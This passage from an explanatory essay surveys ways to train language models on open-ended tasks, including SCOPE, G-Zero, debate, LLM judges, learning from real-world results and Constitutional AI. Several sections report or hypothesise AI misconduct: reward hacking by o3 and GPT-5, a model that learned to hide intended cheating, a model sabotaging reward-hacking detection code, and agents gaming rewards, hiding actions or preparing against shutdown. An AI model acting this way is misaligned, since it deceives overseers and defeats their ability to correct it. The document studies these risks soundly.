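L is a multiplier that penalizes long answers. It equals 1 up to 1,024 tokens, then falls smoothly to 0.05 at 2,048 tokens. An answer that meets four of five criteria earns 0.8 from the first term at 1,000 tokens, 0.42 at 1,536 and 0.04 beyond 2,048.

### What SCOPE achieved

Kwan and colleagues tested three models on eight open-ended benchmarks, covering tasks such as research reports, planning, health advice and creative writing. For comparison, they trained the same models on about 9,000 curated prompts, using SCOPE's frozen judge but rubrics from stronger models.

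| Model and test | Untrained | Curated prompts | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, all eight benchmarks | 24.4 | 33.4 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, all eight benchmarks | 37.7 | 41.5 | 43.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B, all eight benchmarks | 30.7 | 39.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, creative writing only | 8.5 | 11.9 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, creative writing only | 24.9 | 21.0 | 28.4 |
| OLMo-3-7B, creative writing only | 14.8 | 12.8 | 18.7 |

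SCOPE did slightly better than the curated prompts with two of the models and slightly worse with the third. As with *Absolute Zero*, a model's own tasks were about as useful as a good collection curated by humans.

The rise from 24.4 to 34.8 overstates how much better Qwen2.5-7B became at writing answers. Of those 10.4 points, 6.5 came in the first round, when the untrained models learned the format for searching over several turns. Later gains came from both searching and writing. Kwan and colleagues took Qwen3-8B after one round and replaced either its searches or its answer-writing with those of the third-round model. On a benchmark of research questions, the better searches added 2.2 points and the better writing added 3.5.

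The models also improved on short factual questions, although SCOPE trained them only on long ones. Qwen2.5-7B went from 45.9% to 59.7%. This is stronger evidence than the open-ended scores because these questions have known answers. But part of this gain, too, came from learning to search.

The improvement in creative writing is surprising, since the method rewards facts from Wikipedia. It seems to depend on having essays and articles among the tasks. When Kwan and colleagues left those out, Qwen3-8B's creative writing score fell to 20.3, lower than before training.

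Training with rubrics can also make a model favour one kind of writing. DR Tulu, a model trained with rubrics from GPT-4.1 to write research reports, scored 70.1 on one research benchmark, compared with 57.6 for SCOPE. In creative writing, it scored 4.4, down from 24.9 for the model it started from. DR Tulu and SCOPE differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of rubrics, but a plausible cause of the drop is that DR Tulu learned a report-writing style that meets research criteria.

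### What happened without the safeguards

Kwan and colleagues removed parts of SCOPE one at a time and trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds.

| Version | Average on the eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 37.7 |
| Full SCOPE | 43.1 |
| Challenger stops learning after the first round | 40.5 |
| No gate on the challenger's tasks | 37.4 |
| No length penalty | 32.8 |

Without the gate, the challenger wrote generic tasks that had little to do with the document. The solver scored moderately well on them, which was enough to give the challenger a high reward. Without the length penalty, the solver wrote longer and longer answers because the judge tended to prefer them. It also shortened its private reasoning to leave more room for the visible answer, and training eventually collapsed.

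Both of these versions stayed close to full SCOPE for the first two rounds and fell behind only in the third, so a developer who stopped after two rounds would have concluded that neither safeguard mattered. With the safeguards in place, Qwen3-8B improved through the sixth round, reaching 44.8, though that round added only 0.4 points.

The judge's ability to write rubrics mattered more than its ability to apply them. Varying the size of the grading model between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters changed the average score by at most 0.7 points. Using a 4-billion-parameter model to write the rubrics lowered the average by 2.8 points, while using a 32-billion-parameter model raised it by 0.5.

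For a SCOPE task about a businessman's plan for a basketball arena, the smallest model's rubric required an accurate summary of the "financial details and project goals", which almost any answer on the topic could arguably meet. The 8-billion-parameter model's rubric required the answer to mention the $150 million project, the 2001 proposal and the $125,000 purchase of a team in 2003. Good rubrics in SCOPE are mostly lists of facts, so grading is close to checking facts, which a small model can do. The result is therefore limited evidence about tasks such as writing a eulogy, where a list of facts captures little of what makes the answer good.

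SCOPE collects no new human ratings, but it still depends on human preference. All three starting models had already been trained to follow instructions. The judge is a copy of the starting model, so its standards come from human text and earlier tuning. Kwan and colleagues added a length penalty because the judge favored longer answers, which they didn't consider better. The benchmark scores also depend on a model's judgment, since another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded the open-ended answers. Because the grader was a different model, the solver is unlikely to have learned only what its own judge rewards, but the two judges could still share preferences that people don't have.

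Freezing the judge prevents the kind of grade inflation that *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reported, but it also means that the judge never corrects its own mistakes. The rubrics can require new facts as the challenger finds new documents, but the judge's standard for a well-argued essay doesn't change.

### Learning from hints

*G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes the judge. R-Zero, by several of the same researchers, uses a majority vote, which can't work on essays because no two attempts are the same. G-Zero instead relies on the idea that a model usually writes a better answer after a good hint.

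A proposer writes a request and a short hint. In one example that the researchers put in the proposer's instructions, the request is for a resignation email. The hint is to thank the manager for specific experiences, keep the reason for leaving brief and offer to help with the handover. A second model, the generator, first answers the request without the hint. The reward, called Hint-δ, then measures how much less likely that unaided answer becomes once the generator has seen the hint:

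δ = average over the answer's tokens of [ log P(token, without the hint) − log P(token, with the hint) ]

Each token's probability also depends on the tokens before it. If the typical token had a probability of 0.80 without the hint and 0.76 with it, δ is log(0.80/0.76), or about 0.05, which was typical of the first round's training data. If the generator would have done what the hint says anyway, its answer is about as likely with the hint as without it, so δ is close to zero.

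The proposer is trained to raise δ, with penalties for long hints and repeated requests. A 400-character hint gets a penalty of 0.06, which is more than the whole reward in the example. The generator then answers each request with and without the hint, and DPO trains it to prefer the hinted answer even when it sees only the request. Over time, it should learn to write the better email without a hint.

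The training data include only the half of the pairs with the lowest δ, even though a higher δ gives the proposer a larger reward. Huang and colleagues argue that very large shifts make training unstable and often come from hints that give away the answer. In a first-round test, keeping the half with the highest δ instead produced the best chat score, 9.68, but almost no overall improvement.

The reward has a weakness: δ measures how much a hint changes the answer, not whether the hint improves it. Suppose the request is to name Australia's capital and the generator correctly answers Canberra. A hint that the capital is the country's largest city would make "Canberra" less likely and "Sydney" more likely. The proposer would earn a reward, and DPO would train the generator to prefer the mistake. The proposer is instructed to give helpful hints, but the reward doesn't depend on whether they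 are helpful.

Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simplified version of the method. With enough varied data, at least one round produces a policy whose shortfall from the best possible one is at most roughly

ε + √η

ε shrinks as the data grows, and halving it takes about four times as many pairs. η reflects pairs in which the hinted answer was the worse one, and more data of the same kind doesn't reduce it. The guarantee is therefore useful only if hinted answers are better with high probability. Occasional bad hints do little harm, but bad hints that all push the same way, for example towards sounding more confident, could do a lot. The experiments test whether hinted answers are better only indirectly, through the final scores.

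The proof also needs a definition of "better", so it assumes that every answer has a hidden score, linked to preferences by the Bradley–Terry formula, as in RLHF. The target therefore still depends on preference, even though training no longer uses a judge.

The scores after two rounds were as follows:

| | Chat | Following exact instructions | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
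| Qwen3-8B-Base, untrained | 8.94 | 52.78 | 10.42 | 7.19 | 33.95 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, G-Zero | 8.47 | 54.00 | 11.15 | 12.40 | 35.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, untrained | 24.12 | 67.23 | 5.94 | 0.42 | 42.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, G-Zero | 27.86 | 68.01 | 6.77 | 0.63 | 43.90 |

The gains are small, and the average is a poor measure of performance on open-ended tasks. Of the seven scores it combines, four come from a test of following exact instructions, which a program marks, and two come from mathematics contests. Only the chat score measures open-ended quality, and it rose for Llama but fell slightly for Qwen. The most consistent gains were therefore on tests with checkable answers, although the method was designed for tasks without them.

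Qwen improved at mathematics even though less than a tenth of the first-round training data was mathematics and more than 70% was advice, writing and similar requests. Hints about structure may have taught the model to set out its work more carefully. R-Zero improved Qwen's mathematics more, but lowered its average score to 32.59.

The chat score is an estimate of human preference. A large Qwen model compared each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo and was instructed to choose the better output "from a human perspective". Human taste also shapes the process from the start, because the proposer is instructed to write requests that a real user might make and to favour those that depend on tone, clarity and fit with the audience.

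### Letting two models argue

Debate keeps a human judge but is meant to make judging easier. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) modelled it on self-play in games such as Go. Two copies of a model give competing answers to a question and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which copy was more truthful and useful, and each copy is trained to win this zero-sum game.

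Suppose the question is whether a 300-page contract lets a supplier raise its prices. One debater says it does not. The other quotes a clause on page 212 that allows increases after a year. The first can reply only by finding another clause that overrides it. The judge reads only the one or two clauses that decide the dispute.

The proposal rests on the claim that defending a lie is harder than refuting one. A liar has to keep the whole story consistent, while an honest opponent has to find only one flaw. If an argument divides into ten smaller claims at each of six levels, it has a million claims at the bottom. At each level the opponent attacks the weakest claim, so the debate follows a single path down and the judge has to settle only the last claim.

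Irving and colleagues put this in terms of complexity theory. A judge who can check only short arguments and hears from one side can settle problems in the class NP, where a correct "yes" has a short proof. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger, which includes working out who wins in many board games. The result also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake on the last step.

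"AI safety via debate" tested debate on images of handwritten digits, using a small network as the judge that saw only six pixels of each image. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when two debaters arguing for different digits chose them. These debaters could mislead the judge only by choosing which pixels to show, since they couldn't invent any, whereas debaters using language can also make things up.

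In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used self-play to train language models to debate questions about a long story. Only the debaters could read the story, and the judge was another language model. As the debaters learned to win, the judge's accuracy rose by about four percentage points. Accuracy did not improve in the same way when they trained a single model to persuade the judge without an opponent.

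In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, preference training taught a model with no opponent to defend wrong answers about long passages, and human raters made more mistakes. Encouragingly, adding an opponent seems to remove some of the reward for defending wrong answers. But the gain in the debate experiment was modest, and it may not carry over to people because the judge was a language model.

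Debate may depend on hidden documents, much as SCOPE does. In a Google DeepMind study of weak models judging stronger ones, Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate clearly helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. When the judge and debaters had the same information, as with mathematics problems, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. The debaters had no special training, so training might change these results.

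Debate still trains models toward human judgment, because the judge's verdict is the only reward. Perfect self-play will settle on honesty if an honest debater beats a dishonest one 51% of the time, and on dishonesty if the honest debater wins only 49% of the time. Debate therefore magnifies even a slight tendency in the judge, so the claim about lies has to hold for the judge actually used.

Some disputes also can't be settled by facts. Two debaters arguing over which of two eulogies is better can point out a wrong date or a misquoted relative. But if one calls a passage too sentimental and the other calls it moving, the judge can rely only on taste, and more rounds of debate won't change that.

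### Flaws that neither debater can find

In 2020, after experiments with human debaters at OpenAI, Barnes and Christiano described a more serious difficulty, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build a long argument containing a mistake that neither debater can find, even if the honest debater is sure the conclusion is false.

Suppose a dishonest debater makes an argument with 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and every step looks 99% likely to be right. If the honest debater attacks a step at random, it has a 1% chance of finding the mistake. Otherwise the judge examines a sound step and sides with the dishonest debater. Finding the flaw might take far more computing power than creating it did, so lies are no longer harder to defend than to refute.

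Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed a solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One model, the prover, divides its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true and doesn't have to find the mistake. The prover then chooses a claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

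In the example, the estimator would give each of the 100 steps a 99% probability of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the judge has no reason to accept the conclusion. The prover can do better only by showing that particular estimates are wrong, which it can't do if it can't locate the mistake either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent.

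The main condition is that the argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities barely affect the conclusion. The 100-step argument is unstable because even if every step is true, an estimator that gives each one a 99% probability will give the conclusion only 37%. By contrast, if three independent witnesses are each 90% reliable and any one of them would be enough, the conclusion is 99.9% certain, and lowering each witness's reliability to 89% hardly changes that.

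An honest prover must therefore find a stable argument for its claim, and some true claims may not have one. Long mathematical proofs look especially difficult, although a proof checker can often check them. The result is a theorem about idealised debaters rather than a training experiment, and it assumes that a person can judge the smallest claims correctly.

### Judges that prefer their own work

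A developer who wants to train on millions of open-ended answers can't pay people to judge them all, so a language model usually does it. Such judges tend to favour text like their own, as well as length and formatting. *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) had models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between products and between academic papers, based on descriptions written by people or language models. The models consistently preferred the descriptions written by language models.

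Those models are old, but more capable models don't seem to judge their own work more fairly. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability did not reduce a model's preference for its own work and could increase it.

This bias doesn't affect GRPO training if it raises every score equally. If the judge adds 0.2 to each score because the answers sound familiar, the group average used as a baseline also rises by 0.2. But if some answers sound more like the judge than others, training favours the most typical ones, even when an unusual answer is better, and the model's writing becomes more uniform. The bias can also make the model appear to have caught up with people when a judge compares their work. If a model that judges itself scores a person's better research plan no higher than its own, it won't reward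 the solver for writing a plan like the person's, and its scores won't show that anything is missing.

The research group Epoch AI avoided this problem by having people grade models on tasks from its own work, such as planning research and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement.

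One failure by GPT-6 Astra shows why open-ended work is hard to check. In a pilot experiment, it set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented this as an important finding about the models it was testing. The code ran and the figure was accurate, so an automatic test could easily have passed the work, and a person had to notice that the result was meaningless.

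The gap is closing for some tasks. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt. But when they asked it for a graphic in Epoch's style, it produced a cluttered one despite having many examples to follow.

A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, so even the models with the highest benchmark scores did not yet produce work of the quality Epoch expects from its staff. These results don't show whether self-play caused this gap or could close it, because neither model's training is public in enough detail.

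## Could real-world results or novelty be the target?

When no program can check an answer, a developer can still use the answer and observe the results. An expert can read a cake recipe and predict how the cake will taste, or someone can bake the cake and report whether it was good. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) call the expert's prediction "prejudgement" and argue that AI systems should learn mainly from results. David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton helped found modern reinforcement learning.

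### Learning from consequences

Silver and Sutton think that rating a system's outputs before seeing their results usually puts a hard limit on its performance, because the system can't discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. Rating is easier once the results are known. Someone who couldn't have predicted whether a headache treatment would work can still say whether the headache went away. Silver and Sutton therefore count such reports as grounded rewards, even though they come from people.

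The essay's main evidence is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. The essay proposes using the same approach with feedback from the world instead of a proof checker.

Training toward real-world results would require what Silver and Sutton call streams of experience. A chatbot usually deals with one short conversation and carries little over to the next. An agent with a stream would act and learn for months or years, so it could take steps that help only later, or even do harm at first. A health agent might follow a user's sleep and exercise through a wearable tracker, and a science agent might run experiments to find a stronger material.

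The rewards would come from measurements. A language tutor could learn from exam results, and an agent working on global warming from carbon dioxide levels. Since no single measurement suits every user, a neural network would turn each user's goal into a reward. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's satisfaction would then adjust the network. If the network simply gives each measurement m a weight w, the two levels are:

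agent: choose the policy with the highest w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …

user feedback: adjust the weights so that the resulting policy satisfies the user

Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human feedback can in this way direct a large amount of independent learning.

Learning from real-world results is much slower than learning from a proof checker. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, but a person can't repeat the same three months to try different advice. Silver and Sutton suggest that the agent should learn a model of the world, use it to predict, for example, how a user's heart rate would respond to different advice, and plan with those predictions. But the model will make mistakes, and a search for the highest predicted reward will tend to favor plans whose reward the model overestimates. Silver and Sutton also see an advantage in the slowness, since waiting for real results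 may limit how fast such systems can improve themselves.

### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left DeepMind and in January 2026 became a director of Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build superintelligence by reinforcement learning. In April the company raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, Europe's largest seed round (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*). Sequoia and Lightspeed led the round, and Nvidia and Google took part (Crowdfund Insider, 2026). The state-owned British Business Bank put in $20 million. In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). By September it had given six new recruits the title of cofounder, four of whom had worked with Silver at DeepMind.

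Ineffable Intelligence says it wants to "make first contact with superintelligence". Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund that has also invested in the company, describes the goal as agents that discover new knowledge for themselves. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* describes the method as using no pre-training and no human data.

That plan is more radical than AlphaProof, the essay's leading example, which began with human proofs. An agent without human text would have to discover for itself much of what a language model learns from reading. The funding shows that investors take the idea seriously, but not that it works.

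Sutton has cofounded a different company, Oak Lab, with a former student, Khurram Javed. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they consider synthetic data "a big mistake", because the world is far more complex than any simulator. On that view, the puzzles a proposer writes for itself are a poor substitute for contact with the world, so learning from experience is partly an alternative to self-play as well as an extension of it.

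### A health assistant that lowers heart rates

Suppose a health assistant earns one point for every beat per minute that a user's recorded resting heart rate drops over three months. Resting heart rate usually falls as people get fitter, which makes it a plausible measure of health. An exercise plan might lower it by 5, while a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart, might lower it by 12 in someone with no medical need for it. The assistant would then score more than twice as high for persuading users to ask for the drug as for getting them to exercise. Switching to recordings taken only during sleep, when the rate is naturally lower, might gain 10 points without changing the user's health.

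The reward can also discourage good advice. An unusually slow heartbeat is sometimes a sign of disease, but here it counts as progress, so sending the user to a doctor could lower the assistant's reward. If the company trains on the average change across users, the reward can also rise when users whose heart rates went up leave. Suppose eight users' rates fall by 2 and two users' rates rise by 8, for an average change of zero. If the assistant annoys those two until they leave, the average becomes a fall of 2.

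Now add a second measurement, the number of steps the user takes each day:

reward = fall in heart rate + w × extra daily steps, in thousands

| Policy | Fall in recorded rate | Extra daily steps | Reward, w = 0 | Reward, w = 1 | Reward, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training plan | 5 | 3,000 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Unneeded drug | 12 | −1,000 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Recording only during sleep | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

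The drug makes the user tired, so it loses points for steps, and with a weight of 2 on steps the training plan scores higher. But the assistant could also keep the user on the drug and nag them into walking 4,000 extra steps a day. With a weight of w, that policy scores 12 + 4w and the training plan scores 5 + 3w, so the drug with nagging scores higher at every positive weight. At a weight of zero, the drug scores higher than the training plan even without nagging.

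The second measurement did rule out policies that lower the heart rate at the expense of exercise. Further measurements, such as blood pressure or a yearly fitness test, would rule out more. The best argument for using many signals at once is that real fitness improves most of them together, while faking ten separate measurements may be harder than getting fit. The argument is weaker when the measurements share a source, because one trick with the tracker can then falsify heart rate, sleep and steps.

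User feedback catches other mistakes. A user who is exhausted and tired of being nagged will complain, but a complaint that can only adjust w won't help, because no value of w selects the training plan. Suppose instead that w stays at 2 and the user's satisfaction, rated from 0 to 10, is doubled and added to each option's total. If the user rates the nagging 2 and the training plan 7, the plan beats the nagging by 25 to 24. But if the user rates the drug alone 8, because the number improved with no effort, the drug wins with 26.

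Here the result again depends on human approval. That approval is better informed than a rater's opinion of the advice, because the user has lived with the consequences and would stop approving of the drug if the side effects became unpleasant. But a user can't complain about an undiagnosed illness they don't feel. Silver and Sutton's list of possible signals also includes "likes", which are similar to the thumbs-up clicks that helped make GPT-4o sycophantic in 2025.

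### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who works on aligning reinforcement-learning agents, agrees with Silver and Sutton that such agents could become superhuman. But he argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that the pair's plan for steering them would fail. His examples assume an agent much more capable than the heart-rate assistant. It could strap the step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise under threat of death. If asked to help someone learn Spanish over five years, it could bribe the examiner, or gather money and power in case they prove useful.

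In a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver suggests that an agent told to make paperclips would notice that people were unhappy and change what it was optimising. Byrnes answers that once signs of happiness are part of the reward, the agent can get more reward by forcing people to show them or altering people so that they do. He also doubts that letting the user choose among measurements helps, since every available combination might lead a capable agent to do something terrible. He compares this to choosing a spot in "a 100-dimensional snake pit". The nagging policy is a mild example with two measurements.

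Silver and Sutton would presumably reply that people can correct a bad reward before it does serious damage, as their essay says, though it adds that perfect alignment isn't guaranteed. Byrnes accepts that this works today. Developers train an agent, see what it does wrong, change the reward and try again. He expects the method to fail once agents plan well enough to foresee the correction. An agent that can pack a lunch in case the cafeteria is closed can also prepare for being switched off, for instance by hiding what it is doing.

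A flawless reward wouldn't be enough either. Agents of this type choose between plans using a learned estimate of future reward, which can be wrong about plans unlike any they have tried. Byrnes compares this with people who refuse an addictive drug. The drug would be highly rewarding, but they act on other values they have learned. Some people with an addiction even take medicine that makes the drug less rewarding. That is admirable in a person, but a developer would be alarmed if an agent altered its own reward to protect goals that nobody had intended.

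Byrnes considers current language models less worrying because they acquire much of their behaviour, including ordinary decency, from human text. An agent trained only on rewards doesn't learn from that text. His objection therefore applies more strongly to Ineffable's plan, as Sequoia describes it, than to a chatbot that learns from human text first and from exam results afterwards.

Byrnes asks Silver and Sutton to write down a reward function and promises to show how an agent could game it. He is right to ask them for one, but his challenge doesn't show that every possible function fails, and he thinks a good one probably exists. His worst cases also depend on an agent that can overpower or deceive the people around it. If the agent can't do that, it may be enough for people to complain and have the problem fixed, as it would be for most users of the heart-rate assistant. The disagreement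 is mostly about whether people can notice and correct mistakes well enough to keep up with the agents.

One way to lower the risk is to reward only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour. Byrnes agrees that this might remove the motive for seizing resources, but it would also remove the long-term planning that streams of experience are meant to make possible. Other DeepMind researchers have proposed MONA, which discourages long-range strategies that people don't understand. It has an overseer approve steps in advance, so it brings back the prejudgement that Silver and Sutton want to escape.

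Another option is to state the goal in words. In *Foom & Doom 2*, a follow-up from June 2025, Byrnes argues that gaming will return as a serious problem because reward functions are written in code, not in natural language. A developer could have the code call a language model to judge whether the agent is helping the user. The agent could learn to exploit the judge's errors, but the judge could at least recognise an unneeded prescription or a stolen step counter if given the evidence.

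### Programs gamed by their own rules

Extreme agents are hypothetical, but frontier models already game rewards that a program computes. Byrnes cites an older example from the boat-racing game Coast Runners. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and an agent trained on those points learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly without finishing the race.

In June 2025, the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI's o3 reward-hacked in about 30% of attempts at a set of AI research tasks, such as making a program run faster, but in under 1% of attempts at a broader set of software tasks. The most likely reason is that o3 could usually see how the research tasks were scored. It also seemed to recognise the problem, since it said no all ten times METR asked whether such behaviour fitted the user's intentions.

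Byrnes had commented under his essay that spring that o3's dishonesty was a minor training problem that companies would fix very soon. They hadn't fixed it by October 2025. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass only by violating them. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one version. Such tasks are unusual, and clearer instructions greatly reduced the cheating in some settings, so the figure doesn't show how often GPT-5 cheated in ordinary work.

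Penalizing the bad behavior developers can see may also teach a model to hide it. OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker (2025) trained a reasoning model with a penalty for written thoughts that revealed an intention to cheat. With enough training, the model stopped writing such thoughts but often kept cheating. This is a small, real example of what Byrnes fears from the cycle of training and repair, in which developers remove the warning signs and wrongly believe they have fixed the problem.

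A study that Anthropic published in November 2025 suggests that learning to reward hack can make a model misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, and at about the same point in training it began to do badly on tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. It cooperated with malicious users and, when asked about its goals, often reasoned about hiding its real ones. When the team asked it to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken that code 12% of the time.

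Ordinary safety training with RLHF made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent. Preventing the cheating worked, and so did more varied safety training. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable also helped. It still cheated almost all the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%, probably because the model had learned from human text to associate cheating with bad character, and permission to cheat broke that association. The experiment made cheating easy on purpose, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

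If that explanation is right, it is unclear what the result means for agents trained without human text, because they would have no concept of a dishonest or an honest character to adopt.

The problem also occurs outside tests of code. The 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues cites systems that report failures as successes when training rewards them for completing tasks. It also warns that models eventually game any fixed benchmark. A step counter or an exam score has the same weakness, since it uses a simple rule to measure a small part of what someone cares about.

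### Rewarding what is new and learnable

A different proposal avoids choosing a measurement of success. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, describe systems that never stop producing new things. They call a system open-ended, from the point of view of some observer, if what it produces is both novel and learnable. The observer watches the system's output and tries to predict what comes next. Let error(t, T) be how badly the observer expects to predict item T after seeing the first t items. Then:

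novel: for a fixed t, the error keeps reaching new heights as T increases

learnable: for a fixed T, the error falls as t increases

Imagine listening to three musicians, with prediction errors on an arbitrary scale:

| Musician | Error on piece 20 after hearing 10 | Error on piece 50 after hearing 10 | Error on piece 50 after hearing 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats one tune | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plays random notes | 8 | 8 | 8 |
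| Keeps developing a style | 3 | 6 | 4 |

The repeated tune offers nothing new. The random notes are hard to predict, and hearing more of them never makes them easier to predict. Only the musician with a developing style meets both conditions, because the later pieces differ more and more from the early ones, yet a listener who has followed along can still make some sense of them. Hughes and colleagues regard AlphaGo as open-ended in this sense, though only within Go. Its moves surprised expert players, who then learned from them. A language model trained once on a fixed set of text isn't open-ended, because an observer could eventually learn everything it has to offer.

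Training can reward something close to this. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, for example, rewarded programs that a learner could still learn from. Such a reward needs no human ratings and, unlike a resting heart rate, remains useful after the system does well. Using a person as the observer has another advantage, because the system can't earn the reward with output that people can't follow, so it would be limited by people's understanding rather than their taste.

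But the definition includes no standard for what is worth learning. A system qualifies as open-ended if it keeps inventing new kinds of fraudulent email, each unlike the earlier ones but easier to recognise for someone who has studied them. A system that writes increasingly elaborate rules for a card game nobody will play also qualifies.

Hughes and colleagues let the observer decide what to predict, and so what counts as interesting. An observer that predicts only whether an email will deceive its reader counts different things as novel from one that predicts whether a drug will shrink a tumour. Someone therefore has to choose the observer, which is much like choosing the reward. An observer with a poor memory is a further problem, because old material becomes novel again once the observer forgets it.

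Novelty is more convincing as part of a target than as the whole target. It can keep a proposer from repeatedly setting the same exercise, or encourage a science agent to test an unfamiliar material when its measurements stop improving. In both cases, a separate goal already determines what the exercises or materials are for.

### An accurate answer to the wrong question

A system can also keep pursuing a target that was right when someone chose it but no longer matters, a problem Chen and colleagues call frame lock-in. Developers can detect a loop that rewards its own confident mistakes or runs out of variety by tracking numbers such as accuracy on known answers or the share of new tasks. Frame lock-in may not show up in such numbers, because the measurements can be accurate, the training stable and the system honest about its results even when the goal is no longer worth pursuing.

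The evidence for this narrowing is scattered, partly because it can only be detected from outside the loop. In one study that the survey cites, AI agents that kept records of earlier failures made faster progress on open-ended research tasks, but the records could also keep a capable agent from trying approaches other than the one that had produced them. Better checks wouldn't necessarily help, because they only evaluate answers to a given question.

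Models might also learn to assess questions. SoundnessBench, another study in the survey, tests whether they can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones, using 1,099 proposals reconstructed from submissions to an AI conference. All twelve frontier models tended to be too optimistic. Better training could plausibly improve this skill, because models' judgments can be compared with reviewers' scores. Chen and colleagues distinguish it from deciding which questions to consider, and from noticing when a question that still scores well is no longer worth answering. They cite a paper that warns AI scientists against the McNamara fallacy, which is letting what is easy to measure displace what is important.

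User steering may be more useful here than against a deceptive agent, because the user only has to say that the goal has changed. But the user has to notice the change first. Suppose the health assistant has given up drugs and tricks and found an honest training plan. Over two years, the user's resting heart rate falls from 72 to 54. The tracker is accurate, and the user rates the assistant highly. Meanwhile, the user's father has fallen ill, and the hour spent training each evening is the only time the user could visit him. When the assistant asks how the training felt, the user says it felt good.

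## Could written principles or considered judgement be the target?

The user's father is ill, and a friend might have asked whether the fitness training was worth the evenings it took. An assistant trained to improve the user's resting heart rate or satisfaction score has no reason to ask that. It might ask if it were trained to follow a written instruction to consider the user's wider life, or trained toward what the user would say after thinking it over. Researchers have proposed both targets. Others would train an assistant to meet the standards people expect of someone doing its job.

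### From a document to training data

In December 2022, Anthropic researchers led by Yuntao Bai published *Constitutional AI*, a method for teaching a chatbot to avoid harm. Instead of asking people to label harmful answers, the team wrote 16 short principles. They started with a model trained with RLHF to be helpful, so it would help with almost anything.

When a user asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, for example, this model recommended an app. The team then had the model criticise its own answer using one randomly chosen principle, and rewrite it. The model might point out that breaking into a network invades someone's privacy, then advise against it in the new answer. After up to four rounds of criticism and rewriting, the team trained a model to imitate the rewritten answers.

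In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each prompt, and another model compared them using a principle and chose the better one. Its probabilities for "A" and "B", rescaled to add up to 1, became the label. If it gave "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" a probability of 0.2, with the rest going to other words, the label for A was 0.6/0.8, or 75%. A reward model learned from that label much as it would from a hundred raters of whom 75 chose A. In the Bradley–Terry formula, 75% corresponds to a gap of log 3, about 1.1, between the two answers' scores. Reinforcement learning then proceeded as in RLHF.

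People still supplied the comparisons that taught the model to be helpful, so the document replaced human preference only for judging harm. Crowdworkers found the model less harmful than one trained on human labels, and it explained its objections to harmful requests instead of evading them. With too much training, though, it began telling people who made such requests that they were "valid, valued, and cared for", a stock phrase that evidently scored well.

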